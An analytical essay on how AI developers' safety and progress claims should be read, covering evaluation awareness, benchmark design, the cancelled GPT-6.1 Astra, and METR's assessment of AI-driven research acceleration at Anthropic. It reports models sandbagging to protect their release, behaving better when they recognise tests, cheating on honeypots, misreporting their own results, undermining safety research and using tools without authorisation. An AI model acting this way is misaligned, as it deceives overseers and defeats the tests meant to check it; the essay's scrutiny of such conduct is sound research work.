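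A developer that reported only the zero would have given a misleading picture of how the model behaves when it believes the emails. But "some of the time" could mean a rate far below the older models' or close to it. The closer the rates are, the more of the improvement would be due to the model recognising the test. Turning off "fake" may also have removed ordinary scepticism, not just the suspicion of a test.

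### What 43% of audit transcripts can tell a reader

Concern that models recognise tests has grown with later models. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that this was METR's main objection in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and that METR was unsure whether to accept that the model could not hide misaligned goals. Apollo had never seen a model voice awareness of testing as often as Meta's Muse Spark, which named Apollo and METR in its reasoning. Muse Spark nonetheless took covert actions and deliberately underperformed to protect its chances of being released, so a model that recognises a test may still behave badly.

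Such underperformance, known as sandbagging, would make a dangerous model look weak. Apollo had found signs of it in Sonnet 4.5 when the model received hints that a high score would lead to its abilities being removed. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic conceded in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

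Models also seem able to tell alignment tests from capability tests. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models are increasingly able to separate the two, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like a honeypot (a test with a planted temptation). A model with this skill could do its best on capability tests and behave better than usual on alignment tests.

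In November 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that recognising a test had shaped a choice the model made in 43% of its audit transcripts. The figures for three earlier models were 36% (Claude Opus 5.5), 35% (Mythos 5.1) and 32% (Claude Opus 5). For each transcript, an AI investigator examined the model's internal patterns, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence linked awareness of a test to something the model did. The 13% for Sonnet 4.5 counted only suspicions that the model voiced, so the difference between 13% and 43% doesn't measure growth in awareness.

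In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The complaint is fair, because a model would count towards the 43% whether it abandoned a harmful plan because it suspected a test or went ahead because it thought the victims were imaginary.

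Suppose a model misbehaved in 5% of such transcripts. The 43% doesn't determine how often the model would have misbehaved without recognising the tests. The rate would have been 48% if recognition prevented misbehaviour in every transcript that makes up the 43%, but still 5% if recognition only changed which of several harmless things the model did.

It also depends on how a judge interprets the evidence. Deciding that awareness shaped a choice is a causal attribution. The direct way to test it is to suppress the awareness and rerun the same scenario, as Anthropic had done with Sonnet 4.5 a year earlier.

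cheema doesn't ask for a model that never notices tests, which may be impossible in a very capable one. The aim is a model that behaves the same whether it notices or not. Anthropic asks for this in Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how it wants the model to behave, and the 43% suggests that it hasn't yet succeeded.

### One added line

A small outside experiment shows how much a simple change to the prompt can reveal. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the start of the prompt for a honeypot in which Claude models often cheat: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

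| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line | Effect of the line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | 4 points |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | 27 points |
| Improvement from 5.1 to 5.2 | 23 points | 46 points | |

A tester who used only the prompt with the added line would have reported an improvement of 46 points, and one who left the line out would have reported half that. Even the smaller figure may overstate the improvement, because Fable 5.2 could have suspected that it was being tested without the line. If so, its rate would be above 34% in a setting it took for real work.

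The 4-point effect on Fable 5.1 may be due to chance, since a difference of that size would need about 1,200 runs with each prompt to pass the usual test of statistical significance. The 27-point effect on Fable 5.2 is much harder to explain by chance.

peralice called the work very tentative, having done it in a couple of days. Because such runs are expensive, the experiment used the one change of wording that had looked most telling in earlier work. The post was first titled "Fable 5.2 is Very, Very Paranoid", and peralice withdrew that title after a reader's comment raised doubts. Another uncertainty is that the model may read the line as a hint to behave well. A control prompt that described the environment as a benchmark of speed would help separate the effect of knowing about a test from the effect of knowing what it measures.

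Other observations in the post suggest the same thing. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on peralice's unfinished honeypot benchmark, a third of the rate for Opus 5.5. But on an ordinary programming task with a flaw in its grading, Fable 5.2 tuned its solution to the test data and did an unusual amount of work outside the part that the grader measured. peralice's impression was that it lied, overclaimed and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. The same question applies to the low rates in Gray Swan's cheating tests, since a model may be less likely to take a planted opportunity to cheat than an accidental one.

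Some of the cheating was also hard to see. When peralice first skimmed the runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating, the grader seemed wrong because Fable 5.2's explanations sounded honest. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

### When the metric misses the harm

Even a model that never recognises a test can get a good score for the wrong behaviour. Anthropic discussed this in a research post that Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* dates to November 13, 2026. Anthropic explained that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". Ryan reports the company's main examples in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

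The simplest measure of safety is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. A model that refused every question about suicide would get a perfect score, but it would turn away people in crisis who needed support or a way to reach human help. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate work while withholding the details that would make an attack possible. It therefore recommends measuring how often a model rejects harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones.

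The Sonnet 4.5 card did report both. The model wrongly refused 0.02% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 0.15% for Sonnet 4. Anthropic said the difference was within the margin of error, but the figures rule out the possibility that Sonnet 4.5 became safer simply by refusing much more. However, these tests used single messages in English. Anthropic noted in its November post that people often extract harmful information by asking for a little more each time, so a model that handles the first message well may still fail later in the conversation.

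Small choices in a test's design, such as whether questions are multiple-choice and what order the answers appear in, can also change the result. When an AI system grades the answers, developers need to check its grades against those of human experts. If a company changes the test design or the grading between two models, the newer model can appear safer even if its behaviour hasn't improved, just as a new harness can make a model appear more capable.

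A faulty metric can also make a model look worse. Fable 5.2's scores fell on some of Anthropic's measures of harmlessness, and thezvi suspected that in many of these cases the model was right and the grading rubric was wrong. Experts could test this by grading the disputed answers without knowing which model wrote them. If they find that the model was right, earlier gains on the same rubric also become doubtful, because a model can score higher by learning the rubric's mistakes.

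Developers also decide how prominently to report a decline. The Norwegian reviewers at CAISS found several declines in Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The most serious was in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, where Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research, meaning that it worked against attempts to test its behaviour. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at handling the risk of self-harm and at blocking prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

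According to Simula's summary of the review, Anthropic disclosed all of this, but quietly and under a reassuring headline. The reviewers called this the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than its evidence showed. They found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and consider the problem common to the leading companies.

A sevenfold increase could mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%, so readers need the underlying rates to judge how alarming it is. An overall rating like the one in Anthropic's launch post, "low, and similar" to an earlier model, can't show the increase, because an average over many kinds of misbehaviour may barely change while one kind becomes several times more common.

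Test recognition is also a poor explanation for declines like these. If newer models recognise more tests and usually behave better when they do, a model that still scores worse has probably deteriorated by more than the figures show. This argument won't hold for every model, since Muse Spark misbehaved in tests it had recognised, but a measured decline in safety is generally more credible than a measured improvement of the same size.

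### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI acted on such a decline when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes failed to accurately report what it had done, and it tried to use outside tools even when this could create safety risks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short of the company's standard for staying within the limits of a task and telling users what work it had done.

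Jain said the model had improved in one respect. It was less prone to "laziness", such as giving up when a task became hard. This improvement may be connected to the decline, since a more persistent model is more likely to use tools without authorisation. An overall safety score that rose with persistence could have hidden the decline.

The cancellation is evidence against the most cynical view of these tests, that companies design them so every model passes. The timing was awkward for OpenAI, because Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same day and OpenAI's developer conference was just about to start. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that OpenAI gave no new date for the model. OpenAI was also under pressure to be careful, because Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from releasing new models without outside safety checks.

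Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI plans to keep the base model and put it through more reinforcement learning for later versions of GPT-6. OpenAI's research in 2025 found that reinforcement learning tends to make models more aware of tests. If a later version passes the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, the extra training may have made it more honest about its work, or quicker to notice when it is being tested. OpenAI could find out which by rerunning those tests on both versions with their recognition of tests suppressed.

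## Was Anthropic's faster progress due to its researchers or to its AI?

In April 2026, Anthropic found that its models were improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before. Its safety framework sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of the company's progress, so Anthropic had to decide whether AI was the cause. The company credited its human researchers and concluded that its models had not reached the threshold. In November, METR reported on an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI.

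### The threshold and the slope ratio

Anthropic's models reach the threshold when their use in research doubles the pace of AI progress, so that the company achieves in one year what would otherwise take two. A doubling that came from hiring or a lucky discovery would not count. The threshold counts only speedups from AI because each better model can speed up work on the next, and dangerous abilities could then appear before anyone has prepared for them.

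Anthropic measures its pace with the AECI. In the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the AECI is based, each model has a single level of ability and each benchmark has a level of difficulty. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

$$s_{mb} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an α of 0.1, a model with an ability of 150 should score 50% and a model with an ability of 160 should score 73%. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores, so the index can place two models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

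Anthropic then takes the models that set a new company record, plots their scores over time, and fits a line that can bend. The slope ratio is the number of points gained per year after the bend divided by the number gained per year before it. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview results, gives two versions of this ratio, which differ because the line bends in a different place in each. The slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year in one version, a ratio of 1.86, and from 15.7 to 67.4 in the other, a ratio of 4.3.

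A rough calculation shows why the date of the bend matters so much. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it reported that its record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 points a year, and that Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line. Mythos Preview was therefore about five months ahead of schedule. The slope ratio depends on how long Anthropic took to get ahead:

| Faster progress began | Points gained per year since then | Slope ratio |
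| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months before Mythos Preview | 19.4 | 1.4 |
| 6 months before | 25.2 | 1.9 |
| 2 months before | 48.4 | 3.6 |

One unusually good model isn't enough to determine which row is right. The April range of 1.86 to 4.3 was therefore good evidence that something had changed, but a poor measure of how much faster research had become.

### The case for human research

In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic attributed the acceleration to "specific human research advances made without meaningful assistance from the models then available". It called these advances the "identifiable" driver, which allows for other drivers it had not identified.

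Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews with the people involved, who confirmed that the models of the time had not helped much. Anthropic said this was also the evidence it could support least in public, because the details of the research were sensitive. The researchers would certainly know if a model had supplied the main idea, but they would find it harder to judge small amounts of help spread over months. The threshold concerns the pace of progress, so timing matters as much as the idea. If Claude wrote the code for an experiment and the result arrived a week earlier, Claude partly determined when the advance came, even though the idea was human.

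Anthropic also pointed out that the slope ratio reflects research done before Mythos Preview was available, so Mythos Preview could not have caused the bend. That is correct, but earlier Claude models, which staff were already using, could have helped. The same lag means that if Mythos Preview did double the pace of research, the ratio would show this only after Anthropic had trained and tested its successors.

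Another argument was that productivity and progress are different things. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power for experiments, and a researcher who writes code four times as fast may spend the time saved waiting for results. Economists often describe this with an exponent. If researchers' output rises by a factor L and computing power stays the same, the pace of progress rises by

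$$L^{a}$$

where a is between 0 and 1 and is smaller when computing power matters more. A fourfold rise in output would double the pace if a were 0.5, but would raise it only 1.5 times if a were 0.3. Anthropic's argument is therefore sound in principle, but its conclusion depends on a number that nobody knows precisely.

The fourfold figure is also doubtful, which helps Anthropic's case. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes it to mean that AI is worth as much to Anthropic as having its technical staff work four times as fast, and considers a gain that large very unlikely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were each producing eight times as much code per day as before, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that eight times as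 much code of equal quality would still imply more than twice the research output, though others at METR disagreed. Even if he is right, a gain slightly above twofold would double the pace of progress only if computing power hardly mattered.

Anthropic investigated early claims by staff that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions, and found that the contributions were smaller than they had first seemed. The check was sensible, but it looked for large discoveries by the model itself, and AI could also speed up research by saving every researcher a few hours a week. When METR later asked how AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, staff said it was mainly through this kind of assistance.

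Together, the four arguments made it reasonable to doubt that AI had doubled the pace of progress by April. They gave weaker support to the claim that the advances had happened "without meaningful assistance", which rested on interviews that outsiders could not examine. Nobody had compared the same research with and without AI. Anthropic said it would keep watching for further acceleration, especially any it could plausibly trace to AI.

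### METR's review of the February risk report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR concluded in a review published that May that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Much of the criticism concerned the survey of Anthropic's staff that had replaced the saturated tests. METR said the survey's sample was too small, its answer options too coarse, and its framing poor. METR's research had also found that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, a small mistake that matters more when there are few answers.

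METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, which concentrated on whether the model could fully automate research. AI could accelerate research substantially long before it could do the whole job, and this could contribute to the same danger. Evidence that a model can't replace a researcher therefore doesn't show that it leaves the pace of research unchanged.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the fact that, in the months since release, nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

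Anthropic planned to revise its report, so METR wrote a second version of the review that accounted for the expected changes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* keeps the objections about calibration and partial automation, and finds that Anthropic had recently reached a conclusion about automated research that its published evidence could not support. It also notes that neither the risk report nor the review covers Mythos Preview, so it does not show that the April attribution was wrong.

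### A jump or a steeper slope?

In the spring, some outsiders suggested a simpler explanation than Anthropic's researchers or its AI, which was that Mythos Preview might just have been a bigger model. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, warned that the model was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in computing power. *Over eight months of progress in two* cites leaked information that Mythos belonged to a new tier of models larger than Opus. It guesses that Anthropic used about 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train it. That would be close to the industry's long-term trend but could still be above Anthropic's own.

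If model size explained the faster progress, later models should return to the old slope after a one-time jump, whereas faster research should keep the slope steep. Opus 4.7 seemed to support the one-time jump, since it was only about 1 point above the old trend, within the margin of error. But it was weaker than Mythos Preview and did not set a record, so it had no direct effect on Anthropic's slope ratio.

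According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe research had reached the threshold of moving twice as fast as it would without AI. It was less confident in this judgement than before because its most concrete tests were becoming saturated.

The estimates then rose within a few weeks. Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in its card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in its card for Claude Haiku 5.5. thezvi thought one could still argue from the released models alone that there had been one step at Mythos and no other change. The unreleased models, which METR had access to, made that argument much harder to sustain.

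### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of the acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to prevent further acceleration.

METR received scores for unreleased models, records of the computing power used in different kinds of training, and measures of how efficient training had become. It also saw headcounts, staff surveys, and data on which employees were credited with particular advances. It conducted about 15 interviews and met often with two Anthropic researchers who specialised in measuring the company's acceleration. Anthropic refused a few requests for data it considered too sensitive.

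METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress at the old pace in one year. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the estimate is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October.

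The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in fitting the line. Taking the other evidence into account, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks. METR was less sure about broader and vaguer ones, and some of its staff disagreed with the estimate.

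To find the cause, METR looked for other changes. It was confident that the growth of training compute had not sped up, which removes the explanation that had seemed most natural in April. Anthropic was still using more compute each year, but growth at the old rate can't explain faster progress. The published finding covers only training compute. Compute for experiments is a separate input, and more of it would also help researchers test ideas sooner.

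METR then estimated that AI was responsible for around 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. METR had to reach it by weighing the internal data, the interviews and the rival explanations, because an ablation would have required a second Anthropic working without AI. In its main conclusions, METR wrote that a majority of the acceleration is "likely attributable" to AI, which fits that evidence better than the 80% figure does.

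The interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, but could not establish that it had. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of the best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, twice the figure that staff had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Still, they affect Anthropic's April argument about productivity and progress. If progress scales with productivity to the power of 0.3, a true twelvefold gain in productivity would make progress 2.1 times as fast, while a fourfold gain would make it only 1.5 times as fast.

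Readers can't check most of this reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which depended on hidden material. It acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together.

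Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied the same day. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing the sources of the speedup would harm Anthropic commercially and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

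The danger McCandlish described is real, because a method that speeds up research at Anthropic would probably work elsewhere too. But the redactions also shield Anthropic's attribution from criticism, and outsiders can't tell which redactions were necessary. METR is at least a more independent judge than Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that donations fund METR and that it takes no payment for these assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models.

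On the same day, METR also published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), having read both the public version of Anthropic's August report and a private one. METR said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but it disagreed about how fast research was moving and thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold.

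### Other possible causes

A late start could also explain Anthropic's acceleration. In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after METR's report, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's pace of progress had roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. These models are trained with reinforcement learning to get better at working through a problem before answering. Coding agents weren't good enough yet, so nobody credited them for that change. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025.

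Each company had therefore sped up once, by about the same factor. If AI assistance had caused Anthropic's acceleration, one might expect OpenAI, which also has strong coding agents, to have sped up a second time. nostalgebraist asked why Anthropic's acceleration shouldn't simply be attributed to large-scale reasoning training arriving a year late. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives this explanation some support. It finds that progress accelerated across the industry, apparently because of reasoning models.

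This comparison is useful because OpenAI serves as a rough control, but it is weaker evidence about October 2026. METR itself believed that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, so a delayed gain from reasoning training could explain why the acceleration started but not why it continued. The comparison also assumes that OpenAI faced no new obstacles. AI assistance may have sped up OpenAI's research while further improvements became harder to find, leaving its overall pace about the same.

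dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with the help of Opus 5.5 and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fitted the data quite well. When the change of slope was delayed until 10 weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, the figure was 1.69. In these fits, part of the gain comes from a one-time event, so AI would account for less of it. dprkay guessed that the pace had been about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and had reached twice the old pace only recently.

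dprkay also noticed that two of the 11 researchers whom METR quoted had mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. Growth in staff could explain an acceleration only if Anthropic was hiring faster than before, just as with computing power. Another researcher's preferred explanation reads only "[redacted non-AI factor]". At least one insider therefore favoured a cause that the public can't evaluate, and it isn't AI.

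The index may also exaggerate progress. It relies on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that Anthropic may optimise its models more heavily for its own benchmarks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work. He cites OpenAI data showing that the length of internal tasks its models could complete grew much more slowly from June to October than had been forecast from benchmarks. He had no comparable data from Anthropic, so his argument is a reason to treat the 1.9 figure with caution, but it can't be used to correct it.

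METR named further sources of error, which could overstate or understate the speed-up. The period before October 2025 may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look fast. On the other hand, some growth rates had increased again recently, and the AECI had sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

### Do the April and November claims conflict?

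Anthropic's April statement concerned the research that led to Mythos Preview, and METR's 80% figure concerned the acceleration in October 2026. Both can be largely right, because human advances may have started the acceleration in late 2025 and AI may have become the main driver once stronger models were in use. METR's finding that AI's contribution had grown over time is consistent with this explanation.

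The two claims still overlap because METR's figure of 1.9 covers all progress since October 2025, including the leap to Mythos Preview that Anthropic had credited to its researchers. METR's statement that other causes played a "large role" in late 2025 is also weaker than Anthropic's statement that AI gave no meaningful assistance. If AI caused 30% of the acceleration at that time, METR's statement would be correct and Anthropic's would be too strong.

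The change over time also makes the 80% harder to use. Suppose that Anthropic progressed at 1.6 times the old pace in the first half of the year and 2.2 times in the second, for an average of 1.9, and that AI caused 30% of the extra speed in the first half and 80% in the second. AI alone would then have raised the pace to 1.18 times in the first half and 1.96 times in the second. It would have almost doubled the pace by the end of the year, but fallen far short of doubling it over the year as a whole. These numbers are invented, but a similar pattern would fit both METR's description and dprkay's guess.

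### Has AI doubled the pace?

METR's central figures are that the pace rose to 1.9 times the old one and that AI caused 80% of the increase. The simplest calculation takes 80% of the 0.9 increase, which is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72 times the old one. If the causes multiply each other's effects, it makes more sense to divide the gain on a logarithmic scale, which gives 1.9 to the power of 0.8, or 1.67, so AI alone would not have doubled the pace by either method.

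The result changes across the range of uncertainty, even if the AI share stays at 80%:

| Total pace compared with the old one | Due to AI, as a share of the excess | Due to AI, on a logarithmic scale | AI-caused doubling? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 (low end of METR's broad judgement) | 1.24 | 1.23 | No |
| 1.5 (low end of the confidence interval) | 1.40 | 1.38 | No |
| 1.9 (central estimate) | 1.72 | 1.67 | No |
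| 2.8 (high end of the confidence interval) | 2.44 | 2.28 | Yes |
| 3.0 (high end of METR's broad judgement) | 2.60 | 2.41 | Yes |

The answer changes at a total pace of 2.25 by the first method and 2.38 by the second, both well inside the confidence interval. At a pace of 1.9, even attributing the whole gain to AI would not be enough. At 2.8, AI would need to account for only 56% of the gain by the first method, or 67% by the second.

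These calculations treat the old pace as the pace without AI, but Claude was already helping Anthropic's staff in 2024 and 2025. In August, Anthropic asked whether research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, so the answer must include the earlier help as well as the later gain. If AI had already made progress 20% faster during the baseline period, its total effect now, using METR's central figures, would be 1.2 × 1.67, or 2.0, which is enough to reach the threshold.

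The pace without AI might also have fallen since 2025. METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely, partly because research tends to bring diminishing returns. If Anthropic's researchers would now be progressing more slowly without AI's help than they were in 2025, the comparison with that year understates AI's contribution. The comparison would overstate it if the baseline was unusually slow or the index exaggerates recent progress.

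### The Mythos 5.2 card and the S-1

Anthropic's estimate soon matched METR's. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, also from November, the company reported a slope ratio of 1.88 and now treated the acceleration as a change of slope instead of a one-time jump. This removed the most reassuring interpretation of the April results. The cause remained uncertain, since either new research methods or AI assistance can make the slope steeper.

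Anthropic said in its S-1 that the threshold was met on the basis of expected progress. An S-1 is the registration statement that a US company files before selling shares to the public, and misleading statements in it can bring legal liability. A company can reasonably use a forecast here, because the slope ratio detects an acceleration only after it has happened, and a company that waits for the ratio to pass 2 will apply its extra safeguards late. But readers need to know that "met" refers to where Anthropic expects its research to be, and that its latest measurement was 1.88, still below 2.

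Mowshowitz rejected Anthropic's conclusion in the Mythos 5.2 card that the model itself fell short of the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. A little earlier, Ajeya Cotra of METR had compared METR's report with Anthropic's policy and written that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already, according to thezvi.

Anthropic can defend its decision on the published figures if the threshold applies only when AI has more likely than not doubled the pace of progress from its 2024 and 2025 level. Mowshowitz has the better argument if Anthropic must act whenever it can't rule out a doubling, or if the baseline is research done entirely without AI. More precise benchmark scores would not settle the disagreement, because the difference between 1.88 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either the slope or the AI share. Anthropic would have to specify the baseline and how likely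 a doubling must be for the threshold to apply.

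## Do reports of success in use show that the AI caused it?

Developers also report what happens when people use their AI, such as engineers writing more code or driverless cars injuring fewer people. Since these results come from real life, it matters less that models can behave differently in tests. But many things change at once outside a laboratory, so it is harder to tell what caused an improvement.

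To show that the AI caused a success, a report needs an outcome that people care about, a comparison with similar people who didn't use the AI, and an account of who chose to use it and for what. That choice can badly distort the result. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. Early adopters were far more productive than their colleagues before they started using AI, so comparing users with non-users would have attributed that existing difference to the AI.

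### What staff say

The Mythos Preview card contains two staff surveys that are easy to confuse. In one, Anthropic asked 18 people about the model's strengths and limits. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its harness. Anthropic suspected that discussing the question with respondents would lower these numbers, as it had for the previous model, but it did not hold those discussions. This survey gives no figure for productivity.

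The fourfold gain comes from a separate survey, which METR identifies as a Slack poll of 130 people. Anthropic reports that the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

Self-reported gains have grown quickly. In August 2025, 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers reported a boost of about 50%. By autumn 2026, respondents to the informal polls that METR considered very weak evidence reported a twelvefold boost. Better models probably explain part of the increase, but the autumn polls covered users of one internal model, who may be the people it helps most.

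The answer also depends on whether the question is about speed or value. Suppose an engineer uses AI to finish a normal 40-hour week's work in 30 hours, and spends the other 10 on a dashboard that would have taken 80 hours by hand. The engineer has done 120 hours of work in 40, a threefold gain in speed, but if nobody much needed the dashboard, the value of the week's work has hardly changed.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and tried to separate gains in speed from gains in value. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, but only a gain of 1.4 to 2 times in value, depending on the question's wording. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest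 estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how often people overestimate. The sample was not representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

Redwood Research approached the fourfold figure from the other direction and asked what would follow if it were literally true. It assumed that two-thirds of AI progress comes from better methods and one-third from larger training runs. If AI makes a company's staff L times as fast, the pace of progress then rises by a factor of

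$$\tfrac{2}{3}L^{0.55} + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

A true fourfold gain would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. Redwood guessed that the gain was 1.55 times, which by the same formula would make progress 1.18 times as fast. The formula's exponent is also uncertain. Redwood found 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and with those values a fourfold gain would make progress 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast, respectively.

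Anthropic had written that doubling the pace would take a roughly fortyfold gain, about ten times the one it observed. In Redwood's formula, that requires an exponent of about 0.25, lower than any value Redwood considered. Either Anthropic thinks researchers' time matters very little compared with computing power, or it doesn't take literally the fourfold gain its staff reported. Readers can't tell which, because Anthropic published little about the survey and nothing about the model behind this estimate.

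### Trials that assign AI at random

A randomised trial can measure AI's effect without relying on self-reports or letting users choose when to use AI. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do, then decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, and this error is the main reason to distrust surveys like Anthropic's.

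Earlier trials gave a more favourable result. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company, in which a random subset of 4,867 developers received an AI tool that suggests code as they type. Developers with access completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the tools, developers and measured outcomes were different.

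METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reported the results alongside the earlier one:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| 10 who returned for the second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

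Both later intervals include zero effect. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but called its data an unreliable guide to how much. Some developers wouldn't join the study because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

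A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a developer has eight 5-hour tasks, on which AI saves 10% of the time, and two 20-hour tasks, which AI cuts to 2 hours each. All ten take 80 hours without AI and 40 with it, a saving of 50%. If the developer submits only the eight 5-hour tasks, the trial will find a saving of 10%.

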